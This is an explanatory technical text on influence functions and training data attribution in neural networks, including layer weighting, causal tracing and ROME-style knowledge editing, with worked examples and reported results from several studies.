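In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used relative influence to study how language models learn grammatical rules from sentences that don't directly demonstrate them. They trained five transformers, each with about 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". They set aside the sentences that directly demonstrated the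 rule, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained each model from the same random starting weights.

For every phenomenon in every model, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that shared vocabulary with the test pairs also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when the researchers removed its own influential sentences, but by only 0.3 points when they removed those of another phenomenon.

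This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of examples that matter even when the model is retrained from scratch. It is consistent with the poor results for single images, because the effect of removing one example is easily lost among other differences between two training runs. The largest drops were generally on phenomena the models hadn't learned well, including one with an accuracy of only 31% before any removal. The comparison groups didn't include sentences chosen by gradients alone, so we can't tell how much the curvature contributed.

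### Estimating curvature by sampling

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without inverting the Hessian. The method samples parameters near their trained values by taking gradient steps with added random noise and a penalty for moving too far away. At each step, it records the loss on the training example and on the query. The influence is minus the covariance of the two losses. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on the example should reduce the loss on the query.

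The method works because parameters with low curvature vary more. If the loss is approximately quadratic, a parameter's variance is one divided by its curvature. In the two-parameter example, the variances are 0.01 and 1. Multiplying each by the parameter's training and query gradients gives 0.1 and 1, the same sizes as before. In general, the leading term of the Bayesian score is the damped influence function, but the score also includes effects not captured by the gradients and Hessian at a single point. A normalised version uses the correlation instead of the covariance, which prevents examples with highly variable losses from dominating.

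To test the method, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10. They predicted each query's loss by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, then calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. The Bayesian scores performed about as well as EK-FAC, and both consistently beat plain gradient similarity, which multiplies the training and query gradients and ignores curvature. They also beat TRAK, though Kreer and colleagues used TRAK with a single model, and averaging over several might have improved it.

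Curvature helped much less in a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter model Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The average correlation was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.110 for the Bayesian scores, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. EK-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity is small compared with that variation. The Bayesian result was low even though it was the best from a wide search over settings, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling language models' parameters properly.

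Even on images, the results varied substantially when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds. They suggest that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture how individual examples affect a retrained model.

Crude approximations to the inverse may be part of the problem. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, introduce ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and refines its estimate with repeated updates similar to LiSSA's. Each update uses EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature to take suitable steps in steep and flat directions, so ASTRA needs fewer updates than the ordinary iterative method. They found that a more accurate inverse can significantly improve attribution. According to Kreer and colleagues, ASTRA requires hundreds of additional updates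 for each query.

But a better inverse doesn't correct the error caused by a large change in the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) describes the estimate for a group of examples as a first-order approximation to the group's PBRF. To first order, a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. In the example with 20 copies, the curvature and inverse are exact, yet the estimate for removing ten "yes" copies is still almost a third too small.

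### Removing influential examples or rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence functions can help change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned four language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to change how often the models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to rank all the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such refusals. The highest-scoring examples should encourage refusal, and the lowest-scoring ones should discourage it. They then selected 2.5% of the data from either end and fine-tuned the original models again with those examples deleted, counted twice or rewritten.

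Deleting examples or counting them twice is a much larger version of the change that the formula describes. Neither had a reliable effect, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. When the researchers applied the same method to refusals of harmful requests, deleting the supposedly helpful examples and deleting the supposedly harmful ones both gave a score of 78.4% on one benchmark, compared with 79.2% for the original training data.

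Rewriting the selected examples worked much better. The researchers kept each question and replaced its answer with a refusal. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring examples rewritten | Lowest-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
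| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models also refused more questions they should have answered. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68% when the researchers rewrote the lowest-scoring examples.

Influence functions had identified useful examples even though they failed to predict the effects of reweighting. Many of the highest- and lowest-ranked examples were about questions with no clear answer. Deleting some of them may do little because other examples teach similar behaviour. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that influence on a typical output is spread over many training passages. Rewriting an example replaces its gradient with one that can point the opposite way, so the original score doesn't predict the effect of rewriting.

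In OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also compared influence scores with other ways of choosing which examples to rewrite, including the size of an example's gradient, its loss, and the product of the training and query gradients without a curvature correction. By the later stages of training, influence scores had produced the largest changes, whether the researchers used or ignored their sign. When the new answers were refusals, most of the alternatives did little better than random selection.

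## Which parameters to count when tracing a prediction to its data

Inverting the curvature is the expensive part of an influence function. Many methods of training data attribution leave it out and simply multiply gradients. A training example's score is then

score = Σ_i (∂L_query/∂θ_i) · (∂L_train/∂θ_i)

where L_query is the loss on the query and L_train is the loss on that one example. A step of gradient descent on the example changes the query's loss by about −η times the score, so a positive score means that the example helps. TracIn, the best-known method of this kind, adds up such scores over several saved copies of the model, each multiplied by the learning rate at the time.

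The sum runs over all parameters, so it splits into one part per layer. If both gradients are ten times as large in one layer as in another, that layer's part is a hundred times as large, whether or not its gradients help distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones.

### How one layer takes over the score

Suppose a model has two layers with one parameter each. The first parameter has large gradients on almost any text, and the second has small gradients that depend on the text's subject. The query is the Space Needle prompt. Text A is about the Space Needle, and text B is an unrelated text that the model predicts badly.

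| | Generic layer | Specific layer | Score | Score with the generic layer weighted by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the query | 10 | 1 | | |
| Gradient on text A | 8 | 2 | 80 + 2 = 82 | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 |
| Gradient on text B | 10 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

B ranks first when the layers count equally, and A ranks first if the generic layer's weight is anything below 0.1.

How much each layer contributes to a score is also partly arbitrary. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by α = 10, as described earlier, leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the incoming weights' part of every score by 100 and multiplies the outgoing weights' part by 100.

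The equal-weight ranking is still correct for a single step of training, because a step on B would lower the query's loss more than a step on A. It becomes doubtful when other examples have opposing gradients. If we add a text C with a gradient of −18 in the generic layer and 0 in the specific layer, the three generic-layer gradients sum to zero, so a step on all three texts together leaves that layer unchanged. The scores are 82, 100 and −180, which sum to 2, all from the specific layer.

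### The case for the first layer

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, call this the cancellation effect. To save computation, researchers often calculate scores from the last layer alone, and Yeh and colleagues argue that this is where cancellation does the most harm. Their cancellation ratio for a group of weights W is

C(W) = (sum of the sizes of all the examples' gradient steps) / (distance that W actually moved)

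A high ratio means that the examples pushed hard on W but mostly against each other.

Biases are an extreme case of parameters that have large gradients but change little during training. Every example produces a gradient for a bias, whereas a weight gets none when its input is zero. In a small convolutional network that sorts news stories by topic, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embedding table were biases. Their summed gradient size was 627,206, compared with 559,142 for all the other weights, but they moved only 0.74 during training, while the other weights moved 4.37. Ranking parameters by total gradient would put these biases near the top.

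To find out whether this affects attribution, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples with the highest scores for a test story, retrained the network, and measured the change in its output for the correct topic. A good score should produce a large drop. They also removed the examples with the most negative scores, which should produce a rise. Leaving the biases out of the score improved the average drop from 0.036 to 0.065 and the average rise from 0.011 to 0.046. They then compared layers, without biases:

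| Layer used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave better scores, and the first layer did about as well as the whole network. But this compares only four layers, which also differ in other ways. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Gradients that point the same way cancel less, so this supports the idea that later layers are generic over the idea that cancellation makes their scores worse.

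When only word embeddings are counted, a text has gradients only for the words it contains, so the score is a sum over the words that two texts share. The gradient for each word passes back through all the higher layers, so it also depends on context. In one example, the word "not" contributed 0.34 for two sentences that both used it to deny liking something, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Start and end markers, which every text shares, let the method compare texts with no other words in common.

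In BERT, an early transformer, the embedding score worked much better than the last-layer score. On a task of spotting toxic comments, removing the top-scoring training examples lowered the output for the correct class by an average of 0.100 with the embedding score and 0.013 with the last-layer score. Some of the embedding score's effect came from matching vocabulary. A simple measure of word overlap, multiplied by how strongly each text's loss depends on the model's output, produced a drop of 0.067. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a single negation can reverse the answer, word overlap produced a drop of only 0.004, compared with 0.198 for a version of the embedding score.

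The tests on BERT compared only the first and last layers, so a layer in between might have been better. Yeh and colleagues also limit their conclusion about the last layer to classifiers whose training changes the whole model.

### The case against it

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the layers between the first and the last. They took eight standard language-understanding datasets, flipped 20% of the training labels, and fine-tuned four models with between 355 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each training example by its influence on a validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy. They repeated each test with ten random seeds.

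They first dispute the reasoning about cancellation, proving that weights with a high cancellation ratio can make it easier to tell a mislabelled example from a clean one. Suppose the two examples have gradients of −5 and +5 for one weight, which cancel completely, and 1 and 1.2 for a second weight. If the validation example's gradient is 1 for both weights, the scores from the second weight alone are nearly equal, at 1 and 1.2. Including the first weight changes them to −4 and 6.2. The gradients cancel because the wrong label and the right one push the weight in opposite directions, and this is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

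The correlation between a layer group's cancellation ratio and accuracy after filtering was weak or absent, ranging from −0.4 to 0.3. In Llama-3.2 1B, the classification head (the last layer) had one of the lowest ratios, 3.1, and gave the worst scores, while the first group of attention layers had the highest ratio, 8.4, and gave some of the best scores.

The next table shows how often each part of the model won head-to-head comparisons when Vitel and Chhabra used plain gradient products. The attention layers are split into four equal groups, from first to last. Vitel and Chhabra tried three versions of the embedding score, and the table gives the best one for each model.

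| | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Attention group 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Attention group 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Attention group 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attention group 4 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, the last layer performed poorly, and with gradient products the embeddings remained competitive on every model, even allowing for the choice of the best version. Vitel and Chhabra's case for early and middle attention layers relies more on two other methods. One divides each score by the lengths of the gradients. The other, DataInf, approximates the inverse curvature but needs too much computation to run on embeddings. On Mistral 7B, the best layers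 gave accuracies 10% to 15% higher than the worst. On Llama, no method on any layer beat removing 30% of the examples at random.

The tests also measure different things. Yeh and colleagues looked for examples that affect one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm the model in general. A layer with generic gradients could work well for finding harmful examples but poorly for finding those that affect a particular prediction.

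A layer can be good for attribution even if fine-tuning did not change it. Vitel and Chhabra froze the embeddings during fine-tuning. Yeh and colleagues did the same in a test on texts with little vocabulary in common, and the embedding score again beat the last-layer score. Fine-tuning could not have stored anything in these parameters, but their gradients were still useful because they summarise how the rest of the model responds to a text.

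### The last layer's scores were drowned out

Vitel and Chhabra also changed how they combined the scores. Averaging over validation examples lets a few very large scores determine the ranking. In their voting method, every validation example that the model classifies correctly gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. When they used several layers, they collected votes from each layer separately. The method selects the training examples with the most votes for removal.

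Voting uses only the order of the scores. On Mistral 7B, it moved the classification head's gradient-product score from 12th place to joint first among all combinations of layer and attribution method. On RoBERTa-Large, the same score rose from 10th to 2nd. The last layer contained useful information that averaging had hidden. Voting made results worse for the method that already divides by gradient length, as one would expect if voting helps mainly by removing differences in size.

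### Learning a weight for each group

Choosing one layer amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn the weights instead. They divide the parameters into groups, usually one per layer, and compute

score = Σ_j w_j · a_j

where a_j is group j's part of the ordinary score and w_j is its weight, which can't be negative. Nobody knows the true influence of each example, so they train the weights without labels. For each query, they maximise

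(average of the k highest scores) / (square root of the sum of all the squared scores)

Suppose there are four training examples and k = 1. A generic layer that gives every example a score of 100 has a ratio of 100/200, or 0.5. A specific layer with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a ratio of 1. Training therefore favours the specific layer, although its highest score is 50 times smaller. After each adjustment of the weights, the method picks the top k examples again. The group scores don't need recomputing, so learning the weights usually takes less than a minute.

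Li and colleagues justify this by treating each group's score as a noisy measurement of the true influence I:

a_j = α_j · I + noise with variance σ_j²

If the noise in different groups is independent, the best weight for group j is proportional to α_j/σ_j². With these weights, gradient size doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying all of a group's scores by s multiplies α_j by s and σ_j² by s², so the best weight is divided by s and the group's weighted contribution stays the same.

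The weights were tested the way Kreer and colleagues did it, by retraining models on random halves of the training data and calculating the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The table shows these correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model | Attribution method | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (photographs) | Gradient products | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-18 (photographs) | TRAK | 16.9 | 23.3 |
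| ViT-B/16 (photographs) | Gradient products | 9.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2 small (Wikipedia text) | Gradient products | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-2 small (Wikipedia text) | EK-FAC | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Stable Diffusion (paintings) | Gradient products | 17.6 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion (paintings) | DAS, designed for image generators | 30.5 | 31.6 |

Giving each layer its own weight improved gradient products on ResNet-18 more than TRAK's curvature correction did. On GPT-2, weighted gradient products still did much worse than unweighted EK-FAC. Weighting the layers also improved EK-FAC, so approximate curvature doesn't provide all the useful weighting. All the correlations remain low.

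Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct for one step on the top-scoring example and measured how much more likely the query became. Learned weights raised this increase from 0.04% to 0.65% when examples were scored with gradient products, and from 1.78% to 1.92% when they were scored with LoGRA, a method with a curvature correction.

The objective rewards scores that single out a few examples, whether or not they are the right ones. A layer that singled out the same mislabelled image for every query would also have a ratio of 1. The results also depend on k. On one set of generated images, using weights with k set to 100 lowered the correlation for gradient products from 9.3 to 6.2.

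### Which groups carry the signal?

Li and colleagues also measured how well each group of parameters, used alone, traces a prediction to its data. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose network first compresses an image and then expands it again. The best groups were in two of the expanding blocks and in the matrices that produce the attention layers' output. Shallow blocks did badly, as did the matrices that compute how relevant each word of the prompt is to each part of the image.

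The learned weights were similar across datasets and attribution methods, with an average cosine similarity of 0.845. Some of this similarity is expected because the weights can't be negative, and even two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. A transfer test is more convincing. Weights learned on paintings raised the score of gradient products on cartoon images from 10.5 to 13.5, almost as much as weights learned on the cartoons (13.6).

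But no single set of weights is best for every question about an image. Li and colleagues generated pictures that combined a subject, a style and a background, such as a watercolour of a Pokémon in a bamboo forest. They checked how many of the top ten training images shared each element with the picture. The figures below are for elements they hadn't used to learn the weights.

| Weights | Same subject | Same style | Same background |
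|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| Learned for subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Learned for style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Learned for background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

With equal weights, the method mostly found images in the same style. It did poorly at finding the images from which the model had learned to draw the subject, although the same gradients contained enough information to do much better.

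### Skipping most of the layers

Although layers differ this much, leaving most of them out often hardly changes the scores. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half of the answers were harmful or wrong, such as dangerous medical advice or code with security flaws. They computed EK-FAC influence scores from all the layers, then from only every second layer, every third, and so on. Even with only every fifth or sixth layer, the correlation with the full scores stayed above 0.9 in almost all settings. The exceptions were medical advice and school maths problems, where it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

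This result can be consistent with Vitel and Chhabra's finding that scores from early, middle and late layers correlate only weakly with each other, because taking every fifth layer keeps some layers from each depth. Keeping only the last fifth of the layers would be a different test. The result supports skipping layers evenly to save computation, rather than picking any one layer.

High agreement also doesn't mean the scores are accurate. The model's error on an example scales the gradients in every layer, so examples that the model predicts badly can get large scores in all layers. Skipping layers preserves this pattern, even if the pattern has little to do with the query.

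### Turning influence into a score for layers

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LayerIF*, reverse the problem and use influence to judge the layers. For each layer, they compute the influence of every training example on the validation loss, using only that layer's gradients and curvature. They then add up the positive values:

S(layer) = Σ_n max(0, influence of example n through this layer)

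They argue that a high score suggests a layer is undertrained rather than important, because the loss should respond less to further training in a layer that has already learned its part.

They used the scores to decide how to divide a fixed number of small trainable modules among the layers of Mistral 7B. Average accuracy on five tasks was 82.3% with the best version of their method and 81.0% with the best alternative. They also used the scores to decide how many weights to prune from each layer. With half the weights removed, accuracy averaged 58.8%, compared with 58.5% when they pruned every layer equally. The pruning result is weak evidence that the scores measure anything useful about layers.

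Askari and colleagues also allocated modules using plain gradient products in place of DataInf's curvature-corrected scores. The rank correlations between the two allocations on the five tasks were −0.69, −0.22, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.44. They conclude that gradient products fail to capture how well a layer is trained. But they didn't measure the accuracy of models built with the gradient-product allocations, so the comparison shows only that the two methods give different results. Still, the ranking of layers depends so much on the curvature correction that it can't be obtained from the gradients alone.

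Even the direction of the ranking is open to interpretation. Huang and colleagues' *GradPruner*, described in the first section, keeps the layers with large gradients because it treats them as important. The method section of *LayerIF* proposes pruning undertrained layers more heavily and identifies these as the layers with high influence scores, but the paper's introduction describes the opposite rule, pruning layers with low influence more heavily. A layer with a large gradient could be important or undertrained, because the gradient shows that changing the layer would affect the loss, but not whether the model could do without what the layer already contains.

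## Where a fact is recalled and where it can be changed

Experiments have found that tracing a fact to the layer where a model recalls it gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change that fact. Meng and colleagues had built a well-known method on the idea of editing the layer where the fact is recalled. They located facts with a procedure called causal tracing and changed them with an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which works well despite the later finding.

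### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher records its internal states and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), and the probability falls.
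3. The restored run uses the same noise, but the researcher replaces the state at one token and one layer with the state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect of a state is the rise in probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461, half of the drop.

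Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original states in the last layers at the end of the prompt helped a lot, as expected, because the model has almost finished computing its answer there. They also found a second important site, which they hadn't expected, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the state there in layer 15 of 48 raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

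They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring one layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs up to 1.6. They concluded that the middle MLP blocks look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

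Individual facts can differ from this average. For the subject "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows" rather than the last word. The layer also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording.

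### How ROME changes a fact

ROME edits W, the second weight matrix of one MLP block. If k is the list of the block's neuron activities at the last token of the subject, the block's output at that token is v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject and v as the value the model looks up. On this view, one matrix stores many pairs of keys and values.

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes a key k* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neuron activities over 50 short random texts, each followed by the name. Then, without changing the weights, it finds a new value v* by replacing the block's output at the last token of the name with an adjustable vector and using gradient descent on this vector to raise the probability of "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original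 ones, so that the edit doesn't change how the model classifies the Space Needle.

The last step changes W so that k* produces v*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the other pairs least. If the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V are their values, the new matrix Ŵ minimises

‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The derivation assumes that W already fits the old pairs as well as possible, so the derivative of the squared error is zero:

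(WK − V)Kᵀ = 0

With the added condition, the derivative at the new minimum no longer has to be zero. It only has to be a multiple of the condition's own derivative, so for some vector Λ,

(ŴK − V)Kᵀ = Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk*ᵀ. We then multiply by the inverse of KKᵀ and choose Λ so that Ŵk* = v*. The result is

Ŵ − W = (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k* · C⁻¹k*)

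Here C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It can replace the sum KKᵀ because any constant factor cancels. The residual r = v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value W currently gives. Every column of the update is a multiple of r, so the update has rank one.

ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in a single pass, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes.

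### The best weights depend on the other keys

An MLP block with two neurons shows what C⁻¹ does. Let the key be k* = (1, 1), so both neurons are equally active on the subject. On other text, let the average squared activity be 10 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, with no correlation between them. Then C is diagonal, with entries 10 and 1.

One way to insert the new value is to follow the gradient of the squared error ½‖Wk* − v*‖². The gradient, −r · k*ᵀ, is the same for both columns of W, so this method splits the change equally between them. It also makes the smallest change to the weights that produces v*. ROME instead uses C⁻¹k* = (0.1, 1), which changes the second column ten times as much as the first.

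| | Change in column 1 | Change in column 2 | Average disturbance of other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 0.5 r | 0.5 r | 2.75 |
| ROME | 0.09 r | 0.91 r | 0.91 |

Both updates change the output for k* by exactly r. On another key (a, b), the gradient step changes the output by (0.5a + 0.5b) · r. The average squared length of this change is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.75 times the squared length of r. For ROME, the same calculation gives 0.91, about a third as much.

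The gradient entries are equal in the two columns, but the second column is better to change because other text uses it less. If we swapped the two entries of C, ROME would change the first column more, even though the fact, the key and the gradient would be the same. The best weights to edit therefore depend on what the editor wants to leave alone, and C⁻¹ plays the same role as the inverse curvature in influence functions.

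ROME reduces the average disturbance but doesn't protect every key. On the key (0, 1), it changes the output by 0.91 r, compared with 0.5 r for the gradient step. AlphaEdit, a more recent editor, is stricter and allows changes only in directions that a set of protected keys doesn't use.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of cases on the original prompts and 96.4% on reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100.0%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three tests. Fine-tuning differs from ROME in other ways besides lacking C⁻¹, so we can't attribute the whole gap to C⁻¹.

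Meng et al. also applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, knowing which layer holds a fact wouldn't help an editor choose which layer to change.

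### Does tracing a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If it does, editing a layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, measured the share of the lost probability that this recovered, and kept the largest effect at any token. Many facts had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time, and calculated the rewrite score, which measures how far the edit raised the new answer's probability.

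At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 points more than the layer alone.

These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores are a better test because they varied more within each layer. The layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. An overall score that also included the effect on similar subjects had a slightly negative correlation with tracing at most layers.

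The rewrite result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a method that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. This finding weakens the objection that most facts are spread so widely that any edit affects part of them.

Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to make the model answer "Sweden". In the task closest to tracing, called fact forcing, they added noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trained the model to answer "Spain" anyway. The table shows how many percentage points of variance in rewrite scores the tracing effect explained beyond what the choice of layer explained.

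| Aim of the edit | Fine-tuning one layer | Fine-tuning five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Give the answer that noise produced | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Give the true answer despite noise (fact forcing) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

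The link between tracing results and editing success was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, but it was still weak, and fact forcing has little practical use. Even in that case, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Tracing also didn't help with erasing a fact, where location might be expected to matter most.

The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects matter. Hase and colleagues checked how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, using text that the original model had written about it. Later layers were generally better on this measure, while earlier layers were better on most of the others.

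### Why the location doesn't settle where to edit

The argument for tracing before editing has, roughly, two steps, and each relies on an assumption that can fail. The first is to infer that a layer stores a fact if restoring that layer's output brings back the right answer. The second is to infer that the editor should change that layer, because a new fact should replace the old one where the model stores it.

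A layer whose output carries a fact may not store that fact in its weights. Causal tracing restores internal states, not weights, and the state at one layer includes everything that earlier layers have added. Restoring five or ten MLP outputs together also makes it hard to single out one layer. Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where the model's internal states carry information about a fact, while editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the answer.

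Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. A new answer therefore doesn't have to replace the old one in the same place, although the argument also assumes that it does. Suppose three layers add 0, 3 and 0 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". Only the second layer contributes to the answer "Seattle", but adding −6 in any of the three changes the answer to "Paris". Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

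Real layers are less interchangeable than those in this example, because later layers depend on what they receive from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a study of BERT as evidence that changing the order of layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a model. Both could be right if only nearby layers are similar. That would also explain why ROME works over a wide range of layers but fails at the last one.

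A further assumption is that the layer most responsible for the old answer is also the one where an edit generalises best and does the least harm. Tracing measures only the effect on one answer, so it gives no information about other prompts. In ROME, that information comes from the matrix C.

The best layer to edit can depend on the editing method. *Behemoth* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic facts, using activation patching, which is closely related to causal tracing. The first MLP block mattered most at the subject token, and ROME also worked best there. Fine-tuning worked best in the last blocks, so the patching result was a good guide to where to edit only for ROME.

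### Where tracing and editing agree

Tracing does seem useful for choosing the token. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They didn't test whether this also holds fact by fact.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same broad agreement in masked diffusion models, which start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as it did in comparable GPT-style models. Park and Jo then edited 500 facts at a time with an adapted version of MEMIT. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in a similar but not identical range of layers, so they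 chose the layers for each model by testing edits directly.

They also found that an edit can fail even at the right location. Edits to the diffusion models worked for one-token answers but failed more often as answers got longer. If the new answer is "Inter Miami", the model may fill in one word first and then have to predict the other from a half-completed answer, but the edit had been optimised only for the case where both words were blank. Including half-completed answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance with the edit at the same location.

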